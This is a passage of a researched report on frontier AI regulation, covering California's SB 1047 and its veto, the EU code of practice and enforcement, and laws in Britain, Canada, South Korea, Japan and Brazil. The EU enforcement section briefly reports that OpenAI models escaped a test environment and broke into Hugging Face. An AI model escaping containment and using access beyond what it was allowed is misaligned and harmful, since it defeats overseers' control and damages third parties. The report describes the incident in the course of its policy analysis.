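In July Anthropic told Wiener that it would support the bill if he amended it. It wanted the law to deter harm mainly through liability and to give the state less power to intervene before harm occurred. It also asked him to drop the Frontier Model Division, the customer checks at computing clusters, and a rule requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices.

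Anthropic got much of what it asked for. The final text left out the division and the pricing rule. Courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its own protocol, which Anthropic had also requested. But the bill kept the customer checks, and the attorney general could still go to court before anyone was hurt. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that backed the bill, complained that Anthropic's suggested amendments weakened it.

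On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amendments had "substantially improved" the bill, "to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs". The company still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous", as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported.

Journalists described Anthropic's position on the bill in different ways. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) lists Anthropic as a supporter without qualification, while Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) says Anthropic and Musk "cautiously supported" the bill. The blog post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews, who counted Anthropic among the companies "pushing against the bill".

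Matthews's description fits the summer, when Anthropic was trying to weaken provisions the sponsors wanted. By the end of August, Anthropic had moved from "support if amended" to somewhere between neutral and support. In its letter, it judged the bill favourably but qualified that judgement with "likely" and did not endorse the bill. The letter was still more favourable than anything OpenAI, Google or Meta put in writing.

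### Open models and startups

Legislators dealt with only one of the two worries that developers of open-weight models had, which was that they could not carry out the shutdown duty on copies that strangers had downloaded. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that an amendment shortly before the June hearing was meant to exempt models under open licences, but CalChamber found its wording hard to interpret. The committee then rewrote the definition, and the final text required a shutdown capability only for models and copies that the developer controlled, so downloaded models would not need what the committee called an "immutable kill switch".

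The second worry was that developers would be responsible for what other people did to a model after downloading it. Fortune quotes an a16z letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment. The committee's figures give this worry some support. The original developer remained responsible until someone else fine-tuned the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the operations needed to train a model at the bill's threshold. Yet a tiny amount of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. OpenAI said that behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. Leaked specifications put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee's staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee safety across such a range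 of fine-tuning.

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and block a customer, but one that publishes them has to judge in advance what strangers will do and cannot correct a mistake. Under the reasonable-care standard, it would not have to guarantee anything but would have to show that releasing the weights was reasonable. Supporters of the bill could answer that companies should have to show this for a model that might help to kill thousands of people. They could also point out that the bill did not yet affect any open model, because the most advanced models of the time, open or closed, had used about a tenth of the computing power in the threshold.

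The objection that the bill would hurt startups depends mostly on the objection about open models. Wiener said that the vast majority of AI startups would have "zero new duties", and the $100 million threshold supports his claim. CalChamber replied that startups would lose the chance to build on the most capable models. Many startups used Meta's Llama models because the weights were free, and they feared that Meta would stop releasing them if it could be liable for the results. Nobody could test that prediction because the bill never took effect. The small AI companies that supported the bill evidently did not find it decisive.

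### Liability for other people's misuse

In a letter circulated on 23 August, CalChamber compared the bill to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with their engine, and "then holding them automatically liable" if someone did. This misdescribed the bill, which by then set a standard of reasonable care. The attorney general would have had to prove a violation, and the bill excluded harm that the developer's model had not materially enabled.

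Californians could also already sue over injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, under a long-standing section of the state's Civil Code that the Senate analysis cites. SB 1047 would have added enforcement by a public prosecutor, penalties and specific duties, and would have barred developers from using contracts to shift liability to customers.

CalChamber made a better point elsewhere in the letter when it asked whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not rule out that someone would later add weapons data to it. The bill did not settle this. Courts would have decided case by case, perhaps after a disaster, and a company planning to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model had reason to dislike that uncertainty.

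### The claim about prison

Some critics warned that developers could go to prison if they failed to foresee how others would misuse their models. Wiener rejected such warnings and, in a public letter that summer, accused a16z and Y Combinator of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". CalChamber (2024) had been more careful in April, writing of "potential criminal liability".

Only the bill's perjury clause could have led to prison. Until August, the bill required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. But perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an officer who honestly misjudged a model's risks would not have committed it. The March version also treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant, provided it reported the error in time and stopped operating the model until it met the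 other requirements.

The August amendments removed the clause, and the enforcement section of the final text provides only for civil lawsuits. The claim was misleading while the clause existed, because it didn't mention that a conviction would require a lie. It was wrong about the bill that reached Newsom.

### Uses, states and incumbents

CalChamber also objected that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", and Ng and LeCun agreed with CalChamber. Germany, France and Italy had made the same argument about the AI Act. Supporters replied, as in Europe, that some dangers fall outside any regulated use.

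A related criticism was that computing power is a poor measure of danger. CalChamber thought the threshold would cover harmless large models but miss dangerous small ones. The bill partly addressed this by letting a state agency change the number of operations from 2027, but the agency could not change the $100 million minimum. If training became cheaper, equally dangerous models could fall below that minimum, and the Assembly committee acknowledged that the legislature might then have to pass another law.

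Opponents wanted Congress or federal agencies to set the rules. CalChamber argued that a state law was unnecessary, pointing to draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and to the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had made at the White House in July 2023. Wiener cited the same commitments as evidence that the companies could comply with a state law. He told KQED, "We're simply requiring these labs to perform the safety testing" they had promised. He said he would support a federal law but did not expect Congress to pass one soon. Under the bill, federal law would prevail wherever the two conflicted.

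Critics also argued that the bill would protect the largest developers from competition. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, said it would "entrench the largest incumbent players", partly because early versions exempted models derived from existing ones. The June amendments removed much of that exemption. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which suggests they did not expect it to shut out their rivals. Among large developers, the charge might fit only Anthropic, which came to view the bill favorably only after winning amendments that also reduced its own burdens.

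Early drafts of the bill included help for smaller competitors. One pricing rule would have stopped cloud companies and model developers from favouring some customers over others. Economic Security California Action supported the rule because Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled so much of the computing power, but it was removed before the final vote. A plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, stayed in the bill but depended on future funding.

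The two sides disagreed about the risks of AI, but a company leader's stated belief in catastrophic risk did not reliably predict how the company would respond to a law with penalties. The Chamber of Progress dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction", while Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth". A 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority was signed by Hinton, Bengio and Amodei, and also by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies both opposed the bill.

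### Polls with opposite results

Wiener's side claimed overwhelming public support, and CalChamber claimed the reverse. Each had polls to cite:

| Who commissioned it | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm if developers had not taken precautions | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | The same | 65% | 25% |
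| AI Policy Institute, late August | The same | 70% | 13% |
| CalChamber | A new state agency, fines on small startups, and companies leaving California | 28% | 46% |

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked a question that summarised the bill's aims fairly but mentioned none of its costs. CalChamber's question was worse. The group told people that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying "state bureaucrats", then asked for their opinion "given everything you just read". But a company had a developer's duties under the bill only if it spent more than $100 million on training, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model.

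Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beforehand, so the polls mainly measured reactions to two descriptions of it. The results suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety tests for powerful AI, but they cannot show whether the same people would have supported the bill after hearing a fair account of both sides.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* reproduces the roll call, including the names of all 48 supporters. The next day the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, even though the amendments had made the bill easier on developers.

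Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) gave two main reasons. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

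Newsom's first reason suggests that the bill covered too few models, and his second that it burdened too many harmless uses. A law based on actual risk could in theory fix both problems, but it would need a way to measure that risk, and Newsom did not propose one. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the "safeguards and policies" in question mostly meant having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

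In his veto message, Newsom rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He did not mention open models or developers' liability, which much of the lobbying had focused on, although less than two weeks earlier he had worried publicly about a chilling effect on open-source developers.

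Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each house. The Senate had passed the bill with three votes more than that, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short, and the legislature did not attempt an override. Meanwhile, Newsom asked Li, who had opposed the bill, and other academics to advise on what should replace it. Their work led to the expert report that informed SB 53.

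## Europe's code of practice and the campaign to delay the rules, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models are brief. Article 55, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not specify how much testing is enough or when a model is too dangerous to release. Legislators left such details to a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. By then, dozens of European companies were asking the Commission to postpone those duties for two years.

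### What a company gains by signing

A developer that refuses to sign the code must find another way to prove that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, chairs a taskforce of signatories that works on applying the code consistently. If the Commission fines a company, it must consider the company's commitments under the code.

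Signing the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* therefore goes too far in stating that regulators will assume a developer who follows the code meets the legal requirements. The Commission could still find that a company had followed the code and broken the law, but it would struggle to justify a fine because both it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate.

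### How the experts drafted it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, rightsholders and campaign groups, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. They led four working groups on transparency and copyright, identifying systemic risks, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047, chaired the technical safeguards group. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and missed their original May deadline.

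All participants could comment on the drafts, but model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave an advantage to the companies the code was supposed to govern. The practical argument for the workshops was that only the developers knew in detail how they tested their models, but the workshops also let them argue for weaker wording without their critics in the room. The developers still had special access at the end. BeBeez reported that EU officials presented a final draft to them on 2 July 2025, eight days before publication, while companies were still contesting the wording.

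### The safety and security chapter

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, matters only to the few whose models have systemic risk. Each signatory writes a framework that explains how it assesses risks and which levels of risk it would refuse to accept, and gives the AI Office a copy. For each model, it then has to:

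1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.
2. Test the model and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, and hold back the model if they are not.
4. Protect the model's weights against theft.
5. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of its release.
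6. Report serious incidents, within two to 15 days depending on the type of harm.

The public sees less of this than under California's SB 53, because signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Article 55 of the Act leaves testing to the developer, but the chapter also requires signatories to have qualified outsiders test the model. A developer can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The second exception could apply often, because few organisations can do this work and the developer runs the search itself.

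The final code kept the requirement for outside testing, but its list of compulsory risks was shorter than in the early drafts. Those drafts included large-scale discrimination, which the third draft made optional. Under the final text, signatories have to consider possible threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they must fully assess only the four risks above every time. That suited groups worried about catastrophe better than groups worried about discrimination, although both had wanted binding rules in 2023.

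### Who signed and who refused

As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the first list, on 1 August 2025, had about 26 names. Some smaller companies have since dropped off, but none of the largest developers have. Many of the remaining signatories, such as the software company ServiceNow, are not known for frontier models, so the safety chapter probably doesn't apply to them. The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not on the list.

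Meta also refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss's memo *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the code's statement that it helps developers meet existing duties "without creating new ones". Kaplan's objection has some merit for the commitment on outside evaluators, whom Article 55 of the Act does not mention. But Meta was free to reject that commitment and show compliance another way.

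Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, which covers catastrophic risk. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The company said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach.

In early July 2025, Mistral joined other companies in asking for a two-year pause, and within a month it was on the Commission's first list of signatories to the code. These positions are compatible. The Commission had refused the pause, so Mistral's duties were about to begin anyway, and signing the code was the easiest way to show compliance. A signature shows how a company chose to comply, but it is poor evidence that the company supports the law, since a firm that would have preferred no duties at all might also sign.

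### The campaign for a pause

The US government was already pressuring the EU. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's "excessive" regulation, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). Some pressure for delay also came from inside the EU. Out-Law News reported that the Polish government had drafted a paper for the Council that raised the possibility of "stopping the clock" on parts of the AI Act, as the EU had done with companies' sustainability duties.

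Dozens of European startups, including Synthesia and Lovable, then published a letter asking for a pause in enforcement. A few days later, on 3 July, the EU AI Champions Initiative published a letter from larger companies. Press reports counted between 44 and about 50 signatories, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. They complained that "unclear, overlapping" rules endangered Europe's competitiveness. They asked for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk uses and, according to SpaceDaily, on the duties for general-purpose models.

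The signatories' argument for delay was stronger for the rules on high-risk uses than for those on general-purpose models. An airline or a car maker that uses AI in its products or for hiring could face the high-risk rules directly, and the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. The duties on general-purpose models fall mainly on developers, and Mistral was the only leading developer of such models among these companies. The code of practice the signatories were waiting for came out a week after their letter.

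The Commission rejected the request and cited the Act's legally binding deadlines, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*. On 9 July, 52 organisations, academics and other experts wrote to oppose any attempt to delay or reopen the Act. The signatories included the European Consumer Organisation and European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network that had complained in 2023 that the Parliament's rules for these models were too weak. EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) defended the EU's rules as "hard-won legal protections" and asked the Commission to focus on enforcing them.

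### The Digital Omnibus

Four months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay after all, though a narrower one, in its Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the proposal responded to complaints from companies and member states about the missing standards. Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on a text in May 2026, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

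| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

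The companies therefore got a 16-month delay for high-risk uses instead of the two years they had asked for, and no delay for general-purpose models. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the Omnibus does not suspend or defer the model duties. The official reasons for delay were that high-risk systems lacked standards and that many member states had been slow to set up national regulators. These reasons hardly applied to the model duties, because model developers already had a code and a single regulator in Brussels.

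The Omnibus slightly changed the code's status. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a formal legal measure that could have given the code general validity across the EU. Instead, the Commission publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

The Omnibus extended the AI Office's powers, although the EU presented it as simplification. The office is now solely responsible for most AI systems that run on a model from the same company or corporate group, which would include a chatbot such as ChatGPT. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The original Act already gave the Commission powers over the models themselves, and the new powers cover the products that companies build on their models.

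### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained those original powers on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

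On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. The requests do not imply that it suspects anyone of breaking the law.

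It is doubtful whether the office can enforce the rules well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was also unclear whether the Commission could act on the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

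Supporters of regulation also disagree about how the office should use its small staff. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the office must not spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, and should check whether developers had adequately considered fundamental rights (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

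American pressure has continued. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, feared that Washington would treat enforcement as "an attack on US commercial interests", as it had when the Commission applied its digital markets rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, acknowledged in the autumn that the United States opposed international AI rules, but said the EU would keep enforcing its own (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

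### Changes since the 2023 negotiations

Several companies that had resisted the model rules in 2023 later agreed to follow the code. Google had wanted negotiators to drop the upper tier but signed all three chapters, including the one written for that tier. It still warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. OpenAI had argued for regulating applications instead of models. By July 2025 it considered the code a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. A year later, Tom Duff Gordon, its head of policy for the region, told Bertuzzi that OpenAI had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on implementing the Act. Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied alongside Mistral, also signed.

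Meta refused to sign the code and Mistral signed it, though both were known for open-weight models, so openness does not explain which companies signed here either.

Among politicians, Axel Voss has changed his emphasis most. In 2023 he objected that one proposal would cover too many harmless activities. In August 2026 he still hoped the AI Office would not waste energy on "niche concerns". By October, after the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents, he complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission had neglected liability for harm caused by AI. Other MEPs have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act.

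## Britain, Canada, South Korea, Japan, China and Brazil, 2022 to 2026

Most national AI laws outside the EU and the United States cover AI in general and mention frontier models in a few clauses, if at all. Of these six countries, only Britain promised a law specifically for the companies building the most powerful models, and its government has never introduced one. South Korea's law has a compute threshold, but most of it deals with industrial policy, labelling and sensitive uses such as hiring.

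A general AI bill that covers hiring software, copyright and facial recognition also draws in unions, musicians and police forces, who might have no interest in a compute threshold. Their support or opposition is therefore weak evidence of their views on frontier rules.

| Country | Main measure | Duties aimed at frontier developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Promised bill on the most powerful models | Yes, its main purpose | Not introduced; a minister rejected the idea in December 2026 |
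| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Only through late amendments on general-purpose systems | Died in January 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Yes, above 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| Japan | AI promotion law | None | Fully in force since September 2025 |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Some, within a general law | Passed the Senate in 2024; still in the Chamber in November 2026 |
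| China | Planned general AI law | Some, in one expert draft | Dropped from the government's 2025 legislative plan |

### Britain

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that July's King's Speech, which set out its planned laws, the Labour government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Marc Warner, chief executive of the British company Faculty AI, told BusinessCloud that tighter rules for frontier systems were sensible, but warned Labour against overreach.

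The bill was then delayed repeatedly. In 2025 it was postponed further when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright. That summer the science minister, Lord Vallance, said the government was still committed to legislation, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI Bill*. But the King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention an AI bill. Andy Burnham became prime minister soon afterwards and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a place at cabinet. In September a spokesperson conceded that current rules might prove inadequate as AI improved, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

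Outside government, the most persistent pressure came from ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with human extinction. It began approaching parliamentarians in December 2024, mostly through one-to-one briefings, and 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement by May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum. The signatories make up fewer than one in ten members of the two houses but come from several parties. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists the former Conservative AI minister Viscount Camrose, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds, and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

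The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems and describes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security. Signing it is weaker evidence of support for a law than backing a bill. Some signatories may not support a ban on developing superintelligence, for example, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to propose in September 2026 in a bill drafted by ControlAI. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that such bills rarely become law without government backing.

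Supporters of the campaign differ in their priorities. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads it in Parliament, also wants serious investment in British AI because the country is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". She told Ahmed that global regulation had to be the goal (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

Other critics of the government wanted a law about AI that people already use. In a debate initiated by the Conservative peer Lord Holmes, one speaker called for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). Evidence published by the UK Parliament includes a complaint that the promised bill would be too narrow, because ministers had said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". These critics wanted more regulation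 than the government had promised, but they might not have fought for a bill limited to frontier developers.

The Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, addressed frontier AI directly in November 2026. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British rules. For instance, the state has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its deployment, and developers do not have to report incidents or have outsiders verify their safety claims. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The committee recommended several kinds of law, including one requiring developers to prevent harm.

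Narayan, a minister, argued against a frontier bill at Labour's party conference in September 2026. He said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the lawyer John Buyers thought Narayan had overstated copyright law. A developer can train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that uses unlicensed material mainly risks a civil lawsuit. Even if Narayan were right, the law would do little about models trained abroad. Getty Images, a photo agency, had to drop its claim over the training of an image model because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

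The second argument was about access to foreign models. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it legislated, and that testing before release should not become a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that no country could pass such a law alone. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials also feared that AISI might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

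The evidence that regulation reduces access is thin. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier law, so something else must explain its 7%. The EU also has its own privacy and competition rules, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the effect of the AI Act. Most of the large American developers have signed the EU's code of practice and still operate there. But Britain is a smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving it.

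Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The officials' fear about AISI also supports part of the committee's case, because it depends on developers being able to withdraw access whenever they choose. But some supporters of a bill did not want AISI to enforce it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a narrow safety bill as a first step but argues that AISI should remain a technical body, not a regulator.

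The UK government has meanwhile sought some powers over developers through a cybersecurity bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment of 19 October was meant to help the government understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith, who opposed the amendment, thought it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. The amendment could apply to a developer if, say, an energy company used the developer's model.

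No developer has had to take a position on a British frontier bill because there has been no government text to support or oppose.

### Canada

François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's industry minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as the third part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the most serious offences. The government planned to define "high-impact" later, by regulation.

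Companies and rights groups both objected to the missing definition. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta told MPs that the bill was too vague or would burden low-risk systems. Rights groups' main complaint was that the bill was too weak. It did not apply to federal government institutions, and the commissioner enforcing it would have worked under the minister who was promoting the AI industry. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted better protection for workers. In April 2024, dozens of organisations and academics asked the government to withdraw AIDA and consult the public properly before writing another version.

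In late 2023, Champagne tried to address the complaint about vagueness by proposing a list of high-impact uses, including hiring, health care and policing. He also proposed duties for general-purpose systems, which had hardly figured in the debate before ChatGPT. The changes made the bill clearer but longer, and MPs now had to examine a considerably different bill from the one they had been given. Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, urged them to improve the bill and pass it quickly.

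The committee never reached a vote on AIDA. It was still working through the privacy part of the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which killed the whole bill. In June 2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI.

Canada has one well-known developer of large language models, Cohere, which signed a voluntary code of conduct that Champagne launched in 2023. Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, refused to support even that code and said the country needed builders more than referees. There is little sign that domestic developers stopped AIDA. It probably failed more because it was part of a long privacy bill and the government was running out of time.

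### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions. The law gave both main parties something they wanted. It supports data centres, research and startups, and requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending.

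The frontier provision of South Korea's law applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. The assembly left the threshold to the science ministry, which set it by decree. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. When the law took effect on 22 January 2026, officials said no Korean model reached the threshold.

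Industry mostly objected to the other provisions. Startups said they could not tell whether their products counted as high-impact. The Startup Alliance surveyed about 100 AI startups and found that only 2% had a proper compliance plan ready. In April 2025 Hwang Jung-a, a Democratic Party lawmaker, proposed delaying the main duties by three years. The assembly did not agree, but the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

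Civil society groups, including lawyers' and digital rights groups, thought the law was far too lenient. They complained that it banned no uses of AI outright, exempted national defence and security, and gave few rights to people harmed by AI systems. The law treated hospitals and banks that used AI mainly as users without duties of their own, so patients and loan applicants could fall outside its protection.

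The government has close ties to Korean developers. In 2025 President Lee Jae-myung appointed Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research arm, as science minister, and Ha Jung-woo of the internet company Naver as his senior adviser on AI. Both companies were among the five teams the government chose that year to build Korean foundation models, so the ministry enforcing the law was funding companies it might have to regulate. California had used the same threshold in SB 1047 before the Korean law passed, so the threshold is not evidence that these ties weakened the frontier rules.

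### Japan

Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party considered a stricter law before adopting a very mild one. In February 2024 a party working group proposed requiring designated developers of powerful models to test them for dangers and report to the government, with penalties for those that did not comply. A government expert panel later recommended relying on existing laws and companies' own efforts wherever possible.

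In May 2025 Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed a law that follows the panel's advice. It creates an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and obliges companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the companies involved, but the law contains no fines or compute threshold.

Companies had little reason to oppose Japan's AI law. A developer that ignored official advice could not be fined, though it risked bad publicity or a stricter law later, which can be a real deterrent in Japan. Japan had also already dealt with one of the industry's largest worries, the use of copyrighted works for training. Since 2019, its copyright law has allowed this without permission in most cases, unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner.

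That exemption did bring opponents into the wider debate. Japan's newspaper publishers' association has pressed for stronger protection against AI services that reuse articles. In October 2025, a trade body representing anime and manga companies asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works to train its video model, Sora 2. Neither dispute was about catastrophic risk, and the AI law did not change copyright rules.

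### Brazil

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, based on a draft by a commission of legal experts. Like the EU AI Act, it sorts uses of AI by risk, but it focuses more on the rights of people affected by automated decisions. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 also sets duties for general-purpose systems that pose systemic risk. Companies could be fined up to R$50 million for each breach.

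The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) argued that the bill would burden companies using AI and make Brazil less competitive. Large platforms were concerned that earlier drafts had classed the algorithms that select and recommend social media posts as high-risk. Senators removed that classification shortly before the vote to win over the opposition. The Rights in Network Coalition, an alliance of digital rights groups, considered the bill an advance but regretted this concession and criticised exceptions that would allow police to use facial recognition.

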